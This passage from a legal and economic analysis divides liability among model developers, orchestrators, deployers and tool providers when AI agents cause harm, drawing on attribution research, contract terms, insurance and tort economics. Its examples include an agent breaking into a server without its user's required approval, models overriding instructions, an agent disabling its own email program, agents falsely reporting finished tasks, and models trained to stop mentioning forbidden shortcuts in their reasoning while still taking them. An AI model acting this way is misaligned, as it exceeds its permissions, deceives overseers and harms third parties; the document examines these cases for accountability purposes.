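These figures don't measure how often anyone can name the responsible company. In most of these studies, an "agent" is a role within one system, such as a web searcher or a checker. In the 2025 collection, all the agents in the automatically assembled teams ran on the same OpenAI model. If the web searcher made the mistake, the log would not show whether OpenAI had trained the model badly or someone had written bad instructions for the searcher. The failures are also mostly wrong answers and unfinished tasks, so they may be a poor guide to tracing a break-in.

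### A decisive step depends on the definition

Zhang, Yin and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success. If there are several such errors, they blame the earliest. Their definition leaves the steps before the error unchanged but corrects the later ones. A court considering causation would instead ask what the other components would really have done. If Alice's model had not proposed breaking in at one step, it might well have done so at the next, which the definition does not account for.

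Chen and colleagues use a different rule. If one agent invents a fact and another agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it, they blame the checker, because the run could still have been saved up to that point. In Alice's break-in, the 2025 rule points to the model's first bad proposal. Chen and colleagues' rule could point to Y's software, but only if checking such proposals was its job. Whether Y should have given it that job is a legal question that can't be settled by reading logs.

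Experts reading the same records also disagree about which step caused the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as information about the failure instead of noise to remove. This seems sensible for legal purposes, because if three engineers each have good reasons for naming a different step, a report that names only one gives a court false confidence.

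Some failures have no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied customer service agents that handled simulated airline and retail requests. Because the agents worked on a test database, the researchers could restore it and check when, if ever, success became impossible. They found such a moment in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have finished the task.

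This also casts doubt on some high scores, because when researchers label the moment of giving up as the decisive step, that step is usually near the end. In three groups of runs, always naming the last step, without reading the run, was right in 67 to 96 per cent of cases. But the share of failures with a real decisive step varies greatly, and reached 87 per cent among telecom support tasks. An agent that breaks into a server or deletes files has done something identifiable, so Z's case should be easier to trace than an abandoned task.

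*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) comes closer to the question a court would ask. Its method examines how an agent used the information it received, and whether it introduced an error, passed one on or repaired it. In one example, a program correctly found that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. A simple trace would show that the wrong answer depended on the program's output, although that output was right. In tests on four groups of failures, adding these checks to a map of dependencies raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

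### Harm from combination

Jenkins and colleagues note that agents behave differently when linked to other agents than when tested in isolation. An agent that behaves well alone may therefore behave badly when combined with others. A bias can also grow from one step to the next. For instance, a biased search result may shape later tool calls in ways that are hard to trace to a single component.

Suppose one agent searches for suppliers and returns a list that favours expensive ones, and a second agent orders from that list. The order would be easy to find in the log, but the developer of the second agent's model might truthfully say that the model bought sensibly when tested alone. The first agent bought nothing, and the orchestrator put the two together. Replacing either agent might have prevented the loss. Jenkins and colleagues want companies to look for such chains of failure before they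 deploy agents. The model developer usually can't do this because it doesn't know which other agents its model will work with.

The orchestrator knows which agents it has combined, so even if nobody can identify which agent went wrong, a victim could argue that a reasonable orchestrator would have tested them together.

Shapira and colleagues offer real examples. They gave six agents email accounts, a chat service and wide access to their own virtual computers, and invited 20 researchers to try to break them. Four agents ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. All used OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to tools and memory. The researchers found, among other things, that unsafe practices spread from one agent to another.

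In one study, an agent was supposed to keep something confidential but had no tool for deleting emails. It disabled its entire email program instead, without reliably checking whether the sensitive information was gone. One can blame the model for overreacting, the person who set up the agent for not supplying the right tool, or the software for letting the agent disable its own email. Fixing any one of these problems might have prevented the result. The study was designed to find weaknesses, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

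### What is the model's written reasoning worth?

The model's remark that the break-in needed Alice's approval is generated text, and it may leave out what actually led to the action. This is true even though the remark looks like a confession.

Suppose a developer penalises a model during training whenever its written reasoning mentions a forbidden shortcut. The model might stop mentioning shortcuts but keep taking them. Anyone who read only the reasoning would then overestimate how much the model had improved.

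A record of reasoning that shows nothing wrong is weak evidence that a model behaved properly, particularly if its developer trained it on how that reasoning should look. A court would need to know about that training, which only the developer can disclose. Reasoning that openly describes a forbidden act is more useful evidence, since such training would tend to remove it, but it still does not prove which component caused the act.

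Naagarajan and Streif compared what an agent writes with what happens inside its model. A measure based on the agent's text gave a failed run a higher suspicion score than a successful one in only 55 per cent of cases, barely better than chance. A measure based on the model's internal activity just before each step did so in 79 per cent. The text measure did much better when a different model played the customers. Both measures indicate only that a run probably failed, not which component was at fault. If the model is closed, only its developer could have recorded the internal activity.

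An agent's report on its own work deserves similar caution. Shapira and colleagues describe several cases in which agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. Jenkins and colleagues warn that an agent may also sound so confident that a human supervisor trusts its account too readily. Investigators should compare what the agent wrote with its tool calls and, where possible, with the victim's server logs. IMDA's working group also doubted how far anyone can explain or repeat an agent's behaviour, and thought this makes it harder to attribute an action to a particular person.

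### Shared logs, identities and registers

Better logs are the most practical remedy, and researchers have already tried them within single systems. Chen and colleagues placed a small program between the agents and their models that recorded every request and reply, and the tool use that followed, without changing the agents. Companies can also buy products such as LangSmith or Amazon's AgentCore Observability, which organise an agent's records for engineers.

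These tools mainly help the company that runs them. Even if Y keeps an excellent log, Z can't read it and may wonder whether Y has changed it since the break-in. Jenkins and colleagues propose layered records that give different people different access, with cryptographic checks that reveal tampering. For example, Y and the model developer could each store a digital fingerprint of every message they exchange. If Y later altered its copy of a message, the fingerprints would no longer match. The companies could then disclose the messages about Z without opening the rest of their files.

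Jenkins and colleagues present these ideas as directions for research, and privacy is one reason they are difficult. A log detailed enough to explain a medical agent's mistake may contain intimate facts about patients. Keeping less data protects the patients but could destroy evidence that one of them needs. Keeping routine records briefly and incident records for longer would help, but the routine records may be gone before anyone notices the incident.

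Verifiable identities for agents are more developed. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes sign-in standards and commercial products, such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, that identify an agent and show that it had technical permission to act. They do not establish who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that permission was validly given. For example, an employee might use a valid password to connect an agent to D's files even though D's managers had forbidden it.

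*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an independent register that ties each AI system to at least one identified person or company. While an agent worked, software would check its actions against machine-readable legal terms and could withdraw the agent's authority. This is still a proposal, and the paper lists empirical validation as an open question.

A register would be most useful to a victim that does not know whose agent entered its systems. Z could look up the agent and find Y. If the entry also listed the supplier of each layer, Z would know whom to ask for records, as long as Y updated the entry whenever it replaced the model or a tool. Z would still have to find out whether the model or the missing approval check caused the harm. If the agent had used a tool it found on the web, such as the PDF converter, the register would help only if the tool's owner had also registered it.

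## Can the companies settle responsibility among themselves by contract and insurance?

Finding the component that failed is slow and often impossible, so the companies behind an agent have reason to agree in advance who will bear a loss. Their contracts can assign tasks, for instance by having Y test the agent and D approve its payments. One company can promise to cover what another has to pay to outsiders (an indemnity). A company can also cap the damages it will owe the other.

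IMDA's working group considered contracts an effective and efficient way for companies to settle responsibility among themselves. In its example, a company's agent buys goods and its staff review the purchases weekly. The company can negotiate a right to reverse any purchase within a week, so nobody has to find out whether the model, the software or the instructions caused a mistaken order.

A contract normally binds only the parties that made it. Z stores staff files for D under a contract but has no contract with Y or the model developer, so those two cannot reduce what they owe Z by agreeing to it between themselves. An arrangement between joint controllers has the same limit.

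A user's permission doesn't bind outsiders either. According to the law firm FKKS, a federal court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026 over Comet, a Perplexity agent that logged into people's Amazon accounts to shop for them. The court granted it because Comet had probably entered the accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The case is now before an appeals court.

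### A $100,000 loss with capped liability

In the employer variant, Z lost $100,000, and a court set Y's share at 50 per cent, the model developer's at 30 and D's at 20, with joint and several liability. Suppose D paid Y $6,000 in the past year and Y paid the developer $12,000. Each contract caps what either party owes the other at that year's fees.

If Z sues D, D pays $100,000 and tries to recover $50,000 from Y, but gets only $6,000. D can claim the full $30,000 from the developer because no contract between them caps the claim. D bears the remaining $64,000, more than three times its share.

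Y's terms might extend the cap to Y's own suppliers. If that clause is valid, D recovers a total of $6,000 from Y and the developer and bears the remaining $94,000.

If Z instead sues the developer, and Y has promised to cover claims that outsiders bring over Y's product, the developer passes the whole $100,000 to Y, which can recover only $6,000 from D. The table gives the final cost to each company, assuming all of them can pay and local law upholds the caps.

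| Who pays Z | Contract terms | Developer | Y | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of them | No caps | $30,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| D | Caps | $30,000 | $6,000 | $64,000 |
| D | Caps that also protect Y's suppliers | $0 | $6,000 | $94,000 |
| Y | Caps | $12,000 | $82,000 | $6,000 |
| Developer | Caps | $68,000 | $12,000 | $20,000 |
| Developer | Caps, and Y covers the developer | $0 | $94,000 | $6,000 |

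Whom Z sues makes no difference to the final division unless there are caps, in which case Z's choice can matter more than anyone's fault. Z will probably choose the company that is easiest to find or has the most money, which may not be the most careless one.

### What the current terms provide

Y would usually accept a model developer's standard business terms. The table below draws on Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as of November 2026 and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement. OpenAI has since issued business terms dated 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors such documents, reports in *OpenAI Business Terms* that these still contain the 12-month cap and the promise to cover intellectual property claims.

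A private user like Alice accepts consumer terms instead. The table covers Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective 8 October 2025, and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective 1 January 2026. Residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have a separate contract, OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*.

| Terms | Cap on the developer's liability | Outsiders' claims the developer covers | Outsiders' claims the customer covers |
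|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | Fees for the past 12 months | Intellectual property only | Claims about its data, or about use that breaks certain rules |
| OpenAI, business | Payments for the past 12 months | Intellectual property only | Claims about its applications or content, or about use that breaks the agreement |
| Anthropic, consumer | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | None | Any claim related to the customer's use |
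| OpenAI, consumer | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | None | Any claim related to use, but only if the customer is a business or organisation |

Neither developer promises to cover a break-in. Even their promises about intellectual property exclude claims that arise from combining their services with other companies' technology. An agent assembled from several companies' parts is always such a combination, so Y may have less protection than a business that uses only the model.

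Customers' promises are broader, and the caps don't apply to them. If Z sued OpenAI over the break-in, OpenAI could argue that Y must pay because the claim concerned Y's application. Anthropic would find this harder, because it would have to connect the claim to Y's data or to a breach of Anthropic's rules. Y's promise to Anthropic also doesn't apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of law or breach of the agreement.

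Y's claims against a developer face further obstacles. Both developers' business terms exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, with some exceptions in OpenAI's, so Y might recover less than the cap. OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the same exception from the newer terms. Anthropic's terms contain no such exception, although local law may impose one. Both developers require arbitration, and an arbitrator might divide the blame differently from the court that heard Z's claim.

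Companies often release new agent features as trial versions, which come with even weaker protection. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for these to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less, and impose no duty to cover customers' losses. OpenAI's 2025 business agreement excludes all liability for trial versions.

### Who is responsible for the agent's actions?

The section on agents in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, makes users responsible for what an agent does on their behalf and for the payments it makes. It also requires them to give the agent clear instructions and limits, review its actions and monitor their accounts. Alice set a limit, but she was asleep during the break-in and could not have reviewed the agent's actions in time.

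Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for "all Actions" and warn that actions may not "operate as you intended". They also forbid using the service to gain unauthorised access to any system. If Alice had used an Anthropic agent, the company might argue that she had broken this rule and had to cover the company's losses. That would be a weak argument against someone who had told the agent to ask first, and consumer law might block it. If she had paid $20 a month for at least a year, she could claim at most $120 for her own losses under Anthropic's terms and $240 under OpenAI's.

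Local law can make a large difference to the terms for the same product. The British version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also makes users responsible for all actions. But it does not limit Anthropic's liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and paying subscribers keep their legal right to a service of satisfactory quality.

OpenAI also runs a platform where other people build agents and connect tools. Anyone who builds a custom version of ChatGPT there is solely responsible, as between themselves and OpenAI, for its configuration and for the output based on it. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* bind the makers of connected apps, including those that connect through Model Context Protocol servers. Users enable third-party apps at their own risk. Sellers who supply product information to OpenAI accept its *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, under which OpenAI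 owes a merchant at most $1,000.

Tool providers, such as the project management software company Linear, use similar clauses. Under Linear's *Terms of Service Changes* (2026), which apply to existing customers from 11 July, Linear defends its customers against intellectual property claims, and they take on similar duties for claims arising from what they submit. The liability caps, which previously protected only Linear, now protect its customers too. This is fairer than a one-sided cap, but it would not help a customer whose agent had used Linear to delete another company's records.

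A free service that an agent finds during a task, such as the PDF converter, may have its own terms. FKKS notes that when an agent deals with them on a consumer's behalf, it is unclear whether the consumer has received notice or given informed consent. The converter's owner may therefore be unable to rely on a disclaimer that only the agent has read.

### Disclaimers that end with the user

When the model developer disclaims responsibility, Y has a reason to do the same towards D or Alice, and the risk can end up with the user. Members of IMDA's group feared this and questioned whether a company should be able to escape responsibility for a bad outcome just by warning that it was possible. Singapore's laws on unfair contract terms and consumer protection already restrict some disclaimers. The group also wanted developers to explain an agent's limits in plain language and not to exaggerate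 its reliability.

Shaaban, Luccioni, Birhane and others (2026) analysed the terms of six generative AI services from the viewpoint of a consumer in the EU. They cite earlier research showing that people do not understand such terms well, even though the terms are legally binding. They studied consumer services, so their analysis is weak evidence of what large businesses negotiate privately. ConductAtlas found clauses like OpenAI's exceptions to its cap at 281 of the 343 platforms it follows, but those platforms include the retailer Target, so the figure does not measure how common such clauses are among AI suppliers.

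Businesses can be in a weak position too. In its response to the ICO's consultation on generative AI, the law firm Cripps expects developers to set deployers' responsibilities in advance, often without meaningful negotiation. It estimates that 10 to 20 companies or more may stand between the development and use of a popular model. It doubts whether small firms have the power to negotiate contracts that would let them comply with data protection law.

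A large customer can ask for much better terms. FKKS suggests that businesses require suppliers to cover harm from an agent's unauthorised actions, which would include the break-in at Z. Suppliers may make human oversight a condition of the contract. If D accepted such a condition and then let the agent work unsupervised at midnight, it might lose that protection. FKKS also expects courts to look critically at a disclaimer by a company that in practice designed or controlled the agent.

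The case for caps is stronger than these complaints suggest. A developer that earns $12,000 a year from Y cannot easily price unlimited liability when it does not know what Y's customers will do. Without a cap, it might charge much more or refuse small customers. Companies can also change contracts quickly, and those that know a risk can decide which of them will prevent it and how much that work is worth.

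This argument works well for mistaken purchases, which D can estimate and limit. It is less convincing for a model that overrides its instructions, because the developer can correct this while Y can only work around it. If the developer can lose at most $12,000 under its contract with Y, the contract gives it little financial reason to spend more on the problem, although it still has to consider its reputation and claims from outsiders such as Z.

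Legislators can also decide which clauses to allow. The EU's product liability law, for example, bars Y from excluding its liability to Ben but lets Y waive its claims against a small software supplier.

### What insurance adds

Liability insurance makes it more likely that the responsible company can pay, but it does not determine which company is responsible. If D has a policy that covers the break-in, its insurer pays Z, except for any amount D has agreed to cover. The insurer normally takes over D's right to recover money from Y, which is still capped at $6,000.

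Y's insurance may not cover the promise Y made to the model developer. Liability policies often exclude debts that a company owes only because it agreed to them in a contract. Y's insurer might pay for Y's own carelessness but not for the share of liability Y took over from the developer.

Coverage also depends on the type of policy. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, so Z's lost business is more likely to fall under Y's or D's technology or cyber insurance. Z might do best with its own cyber policy, which could pay for the downtime without proof that anyone was careless.

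Some insurers no longer want to cover AI under ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer can add one to a general liability policy to remove cover for injury or property damage arising from generative AI. A company that renews its policy without reading the changes may start using agents without this cover.

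Companies can also buy specialised insurance. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI systems that perform worse than expected. Whether such a policy would cover Alice's agent depends on the policy's wording, because an agent that breaks into a server to complete a booking has done more than perform badly.

Insurers must also consider that many of their customers use the same few models. If an update made one model ignore approval instructions, 1,000 businesses might each cause a $100,000 loss in the same week, for a total of $100 million. Selling more policies to users of that model would increase the insurer's risk instead of spreading it.

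FKKS expects contracts with AI suppliers to include insurance requirements. D could require Y to hold a $1 million policy, but this would help little if Y's liability to D remained capped at $6,000. If Y also raised the cap to $1 million and its policy covered the break-in, D could recover Y's full $50,000 share.

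## How does each way of sharing a loss affect care and compensation?

A company that expects an insurer or a business partner to bear most of a loss has less reason to prevent it. Economists therefore judge a liability rule by the care companies take before an accident and the compensation victims receive afterwards. Their theory applies to companies that respond to costs. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentives would work as well on the agents themselves.

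In the simplest case, one company can prevent an accident. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) writes *x* for what the company spends on care and *p*(*x*) for the probability of an accident that causes harm *h*. The total cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, and the best level of care minimizes this sum. Under strict liability, the company pays for both the care and the harm, so it chooses that level. Under negligence, it pays for the harm only if its care fell below the court's standard. If the court sets the standard at the best level, the company meets it, because falling short would cost more.

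Both rules therefore produce the same care, but under negligence someone harmed by a careful company receives no compensation. Under strict liability the court only has to measure the harm, while under negligence it must also work out the best level of care and how much care the company took.

### One third of the loss

Suppose a model developer, an orchestrator and a deployer can each take a precaution that costs €100,000 and cuts the expected harm to outsiders by €200,000. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. All three precautions are worth taking, and together they would remove the risk.

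Under strict liability with equal shares, a company that takes its €100,000 precaution saves only a third of the €200,000, about €67,000. The other two companies save the rest. All three therefore skip their precautions, and each ends up with expected payments of €200,000. If all three had taken their precautions, each would have spent €100,000 and had nothing to pay.

Economists call this effect dilution. Changing the shares does not remove it, because a company must bear at least half of the loss before the precaution pays for itself, and three companies cannot each bear half. Joint and several liability does not help either. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998) explain in *Joint Tortfeasors* (a tortfeasor is someone who wrongfully causes harm) that under strict liability the two ways of sharing have the same effect on care as long as everyone can pay.

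Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) analyses the same problem among people who share what they produce together. Each person gets only part of what their extra effort adds, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Border's notes on the result, also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, give the core of the mathematics. To remove that temptation, each member would have to receive the full value of a little more effort, but the members' shares of that value add up to only 100%.

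Holmstrom's solution is for an outsider to run a scheme in which the payments do not add up to the team's output. If liability worked this way, each of the three companies would pay the entire loss, with one payment going to the victim and two to the state. Kornhauser and Revesz describe a similar proposal, in which each company pays for the harm it added and the total exceeds the victim's loss. Courts could hardly adopt such a scheme without legislation, and it would be harsh on small firms. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, also found that Holmstrom's solution does not generally work when team members dislike risk.

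Companies can avoid dilution by acting together, because they then weigh the whole saving against the whole cost. The developer could ask the orchestrator and the deployer for €20,000 each towards its precaution. It would then spend €60,000 to save €67,000, and the other two would each spend €20,000 to save €67,000. The companies would need a contract and a way to check that the developer did the work. Checking is difficult if the precaution is a change in how the developer trains its model. Such an arrangement is impossible with the owner of a tool that the agent finds during a task.

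### Making one careless company pay for everything

A negligence rule can restore the incentive to take care without a contract. Shavell credits this point to Landes and Posner's *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (1980). A careful company pays none of the loss, so if two companies are careful and the third is not, the third bears all of it. The table shows one company's expected costs in the example, in thousands of euros, assuming careless companies share the loss equally.

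| Rule | What the other two do | Cost if it takes the precaution | Cost if it skips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Both take care | 100 | 67 |
| Strict liability | Neither takes care | 233 | 200 |
| Negligence | Both take care | 100 | 200 |
| Negligence | Neither takes care | 100 | 200 |

Under strict liability, skipping the precaution is cheaper whatever the others do. Under negligence, taking it is cheaper.

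Kornhauser and Revesz show that unequal shares do not change the result under negligence. If all three companies are careless, they face a combined €600,000 of expected liability, so at least one must bear €200,000 or more. That company would do better to spend €100,000 on care. The other two then face €400,000, so at least one of them would also do better to take care, and then so would the last.

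The way of sharing matters here, however. Kornhauser and Revesz described two firms that dump waste at the same site and a court that divides the damage by the amount each dumped. Under several liability, a careless firm then pays only its own portion, the careful firm owes nothing, and the victim bears the rest. If a court similarly assigned a third of an agent's harm to each supplier, a careless developer would again pay only €67,000 and skip its precaution. Joint and several liability prevents this, as does several liability if the court assigns shares only to companies at fault.

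Negligence achieves this at the victim's expense. Precautions seldom remove every risk, and when all the companies have taken care, the victim bears the remaining harm, as Z might in Alice's case. Shavell adds that careful companies then engage in too much of a risky activity, because they do not pay for that harm. An orchestrator that meets the standard has no reason to consider the remaining harm when deciding how many tasks its agents should perform. Under strict liability, the price of each task would include the expected cost of harm.

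### When courts get care wrong

Companies have less reason to take care if carelessness often goes unnoticed. Suppose a court would discover the developer's missing precaution in only 40 per cent of cases, perhaps because nobody kept the right records. If the other two companies are careful, the developer's expected payment for skipping the precaution falls from €200,000 to €80,000, so the developer saves money by being careless. Shavell's remedy for wrongdoers who often escape liability is to divide the damages by the probability of being held liable. Here the developer would pay two and a half times the harm whenever a court caught it. But to set that multiple, the court would have to know how often carelessness goes undetected, which is hard to find out.

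Courts can also mistake careful companies for careless ones. Shavell reports that companies may then take more care than is worthwhile, to leave a margin for error. An orchestrator might demand a person's approval for every click, which would make its agent nearly useless. If the standard itself is too low, companies that know this will meet it and do no more. If it is a little too high, they will overspend to meet it, and if it is far too high, they will ignore it and pay for the accidents. Nobody has settled what reasonable care for an AI agent involves, so courts seem likely to err in both directions.

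Some kinds of care are left out of the negligence standard because a court cannot assess them. A shorter survey with the same title, *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), gives research and development as an example. A model developer may need years of research to find out why a model overrides instructions. A court can see that the developer skipped a common test, but it can hardly tell how much research would have been enough. Negligence therefore gives the developer a strong reason to take precautions that a court can see, but little reason to do the research. Strict liability gives it some reason to do the research, though dilution weakens that reason.

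*Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (2021) finds that the ordinary test of causation can lead to odd results when several companies are involved. If a court lets every careless company escape liability because its own care would have made no difference, none of them has a reason to be careful.

### Dividing one loss in six orders

When several companies are at fault, someone has to decide how much of the loss each one bears. Ferey and Dehez (2016) complain in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* that courts do not always follow clear and consistent principles when they do this. In *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013), the two economists had already proposed a method based on the Shapley value, a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing what a group achieves together. The calculation starts from the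 harm that each possible group of wrongdoers would have caused without the others.

Suppose an agent damages an outsider's records. The model developer, M, trained the model badly, so it often overrides instructions. The orchestrator, O, left out an approval check. The deployer, D, gave the agent far more access than it needed. If O had included the check, a person would have stopped the damage, so the faults of M and D would have caused no loss, alone or together. O's fault alone would have caused a €120,000 loss. The faults of M and O together would have caused €720,000, those of O and D €360,000, and all three caused the actual loss of €1,080,000.

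The method adds the faults one at a time and charges each company for the amount its fault adds to the loss. In the order M, O, D, the developer's fault adds nothing, the orchestrator's raises the loss from zero to €720,000, and the deployer's adds the last €360,000. The amounts depend on the order, so the method averages them over all six orders, shown here in thousands of euros.

| Order of joining | M adds | O adds | D adds |
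|---|---|---|---|
| M, O, D | 0 | 720 | 360 |
| M, D, O | 0 | 1,080 | 0 |
| O, M, D | 600 | 120 | 360 |
| O, D, M | 720 | 120 | 240 |
| D, M, O | 0 | 1,080 | 0 |
| D, O, M | 720 | 360 | 0 |
| **Average** | **340** | **580** | **160** |

The orchestrator pays the most because the check it omitted would have prevented the entire loss. The developer pays more than twice as much as the deployer because the developer's fault made the orchestrator's omission much more harmful.

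These shares have several properties that a judge might want. They sum to the whole loss, each company's share depends only on what its own fault adds to the loss, and two companies pay the same if their faults add the same amount in every combination. *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* applies the method to firms that fixed prices together and notes that it is already an accepted way to divide the costs or profits of joint ventures.

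Ferey and Dehez also say that a company should pay at least the harm it would have caused alone and at most the harm its fault added to that from the others. For the developer, these limits are zero and €720,000, which is the actual loss minus the €360,000 that the other two companies would have caused without it. The limits are €120,000 and €1,080,000 for the orchestrator, and zero and €360,000 for the deployer. All three shares fall within these limits.

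A court can also give the companies different weights if one behaved much worse than another. Ferey and Dehez find this logic in *Webb v Barclays Bank*, a 2001 English appeal. Mrs Webb, a bank employee whose leg was already vulnerable after polio, fell on the bank's badly maintained forecourt. A hospital trust then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled her whole claim and sought a contribution from the trust. The court valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the further harm from the amputation at £112,008. It made the bank responsible for all of the first amount and a quarter of the second, since without the fall there would have been no amputation. The bank bore £81,947 and the trust £84,006. With equal weights, the trust would have borne £56,004.

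Fair shares do not remove dilution. Given the other two companies' faults, the developer's fault added €720,000 to the loss, but its share is €340,000. If each company paid the full amount its fault added, the three would pay €2,160,000 in total, twice the actual loss. Ferey and Dehez acknowledge a trade-off between fairness and incentives, and suggest that a court could choose the division within the limits that best encourages care.

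### What a court would need to know

For three companies, the method requires seven loss figures, one for each possible group of wrongdoers. One is the actual loss, and the other six are estimates of what the loss would have been if some of the companies had behaved differently. Four companies require 15 figures, and the 14 companies in the earlier booking example would require 16,383 if all were at fault. Researchers still struggle even to identify the faulty step in an agent's records, so a court will rarely have good estimates for so many hypothetical accidents.

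The shares can be sensitive to these estimates, so each company would have a reason to hire its own expert. If an expert put the harm from M and O together at €600,000 instead of €720,000, the developer's share would fall to €320,000 and the orchestrator's to €560,000. The deployer's share would rise from €160,000 to €200,000, even though nobody had changed their view of what the deployer did.

The task is much easier when one injury follows another, as in Mrs Webb's case. Ferey and Dehez then need only one figure for each wrongdoer, the extra harm it directly caused. Some agent failures may fit this pattern, such as when an agent publishes private files and another company then carelessly spreads them. But training, a missing check and excessive access usually cause harm together.

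The method is also useful when the faults are interchangeable. Ferey and Dehez give the example of two fires that destroy a house, when either would have destroyed it alone. The usual test might find that neither fire was a cause, but the Shapley value assigns each party half of the loss. In the earlier example of three companies whose agents flood Z's servers, when any two would have been enough, it assigns each company a third. The upper limit on each share can't be applied in either example, because it is zero for every party.

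### If the orchestrator goes bankrupt

Suppose O has no money when the victim claims. The table compares the results in thousands of euros, assuming that under joint and several liability the law divides O's unpaid share between M and D in proportion to their own shares.

| Situation | M pays | O pays | D pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three can pay | 340 | 580 | 160 | 1,080 |
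| O is bankrupt, several liability | 340 | 0 | 160 | 500 |
| O is bankrupt, joint and several liability | 734.4 | 0 | 345.6 | 1,080 |

Under several liability, the victim loses €580,000 because of a bankruptcy it could do nothing about. Under joint and several liability, M and D each pay more than twice their own share, and M pays more than the €720,000 that its fault added to the loss. Together, M and D also pay for the €120,000 that O's fault alone would have caused.

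A court might reduce that last unfairness by separating the harm. Kornhauser (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, describes two careless hunters. If both hit the same person and either shot alone would have been fatal, the harm is indivisible and each hunter is liable for all of it. If one wounds an arm and the other a leg, each pays only for the wound he caused. If a court treated O's €120,000 as separate harm, M and D would together owe the victim €960,000. To separate it, the court would have to know how much harm O's fault would have caused alone, which is one of the figures that are hard to establish.

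A company also has less reason to take care if a loss would bankrupt it, because it cannot lose more than it has. For example, an orchestrator with assets of €50,000 might run an agent that could cause a loss of €1,080,000. A precaution that costs €10,000 and makes the loss 10 percentage points less likely would reduce the expected harm by €108,000, but it would save the orchestrator only €5,000, which is less than the precaution costs. Shavell discusses remedies including minimum asset requirements, compulsory insurance and liability for a second company with some control over the first. Compulsory insurance works best if the insurer can see how careful the orchestrator is and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise, full cover further weakens the incentive to take care.

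Joint and several liability gives the solvent companies a reason to make up for the orchestrator's lack of care, but it can also make them less careful. If the deployer has assets of €300,000, it can pay its €160,000 share under several liability, so it has a reason to avoid that cost. Under joint and several liability, it would owe €345,600 if the orchestrator became insolvent, which would bankrupt the deployer too. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect, in which one company's lack of money leads another to behave as if it also had none. In their model, joint and several liability produces better care when the solvent company has ample assets, and several liability does when that company's assets are in a middle range.

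### Should rich companies pay for others' faults?

Critics of joint and several liability object that it makes the richest defendant pay for what others did. In the example, the developer pays €394,400 of the orchestrator's share. A large developer may worry that victims will add it to every claim, no matter how small its part was.

But the developer pays only because its own fault helped cause the harm. Without that fault, the loss would have been €360,000. Somebody has to bear the orchestrator's €580,000, and the victim was not at fault. The developer and the deployer also dealt with the orchestrator and could have asked about its finances or required insurance, which the victim had no chance to do. Kornhauser notes that the rule can make one wrongdoer the insurer of another, and a company in that position has a reason to choose its partners carefully. This defence is weaker for a small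 deployer that can't investigate its suppliers, or for a developer with thousands of customers.

Kornhauser and Revesz raise a less familiar objection. Suppose a victim has lost €100,000 and has an even chance of winning against each of two companies, and the results are independent. Under several liability with equal shares, the victim recovers €50,000 on average. Under joint and several liability, the victim recovers the whole sum unless it loses against both companies, for an average of €75,000. If one company is 25 per cent at fault and the other 75 per cent, they pay on average €31,250 and €43,750 under joint and several liability. The first company therefore pays more than two thirds as much as the second on average, although it is only a third as much at fault.

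Whether this is unfair depends on why the victim's chance is only even. If both companies were at fault but the evidence is hard to get, the rule brings their payments closer to the harm they caused. If it is truly uncertain whether they did anything wrong, the rule makes them pay too much. Both kinds of doubt can arise with AI agents. Evidence is probably often hard to get when the companies hold the records and the victim has only its own server logs.

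Joint and several liability can also delay compensation. Suppose the victim in this example offers to settle with each company for €37,500, to secure the €75,000 it could expect in court. Once the first company accepts, the second faces an even chance of owing the remaining €62,500, an expected cost of €31,250, so it prefers to go to court. This happens when the claims depend on different evidence, such as one company's training methods and the other's access rules. If the claims succeed or fail together, the rule makes a settlement more likely when legal costs are low.

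Several liability also has costs, because the victim must collect from each company separately. Shavell's 2008 survey cites estimates that the liability system's legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. In the example of the damaged records, a victim who claims the deployer's €160,000 separately might keep much less than that after these costs.

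## How could responsibility be divided among the four kinds of company?

Joint and several liability helps a victim only once a court has decided which companies are responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability for failures in the different layers of an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, finds it unclear whether existing law is suited to harms for which developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility.

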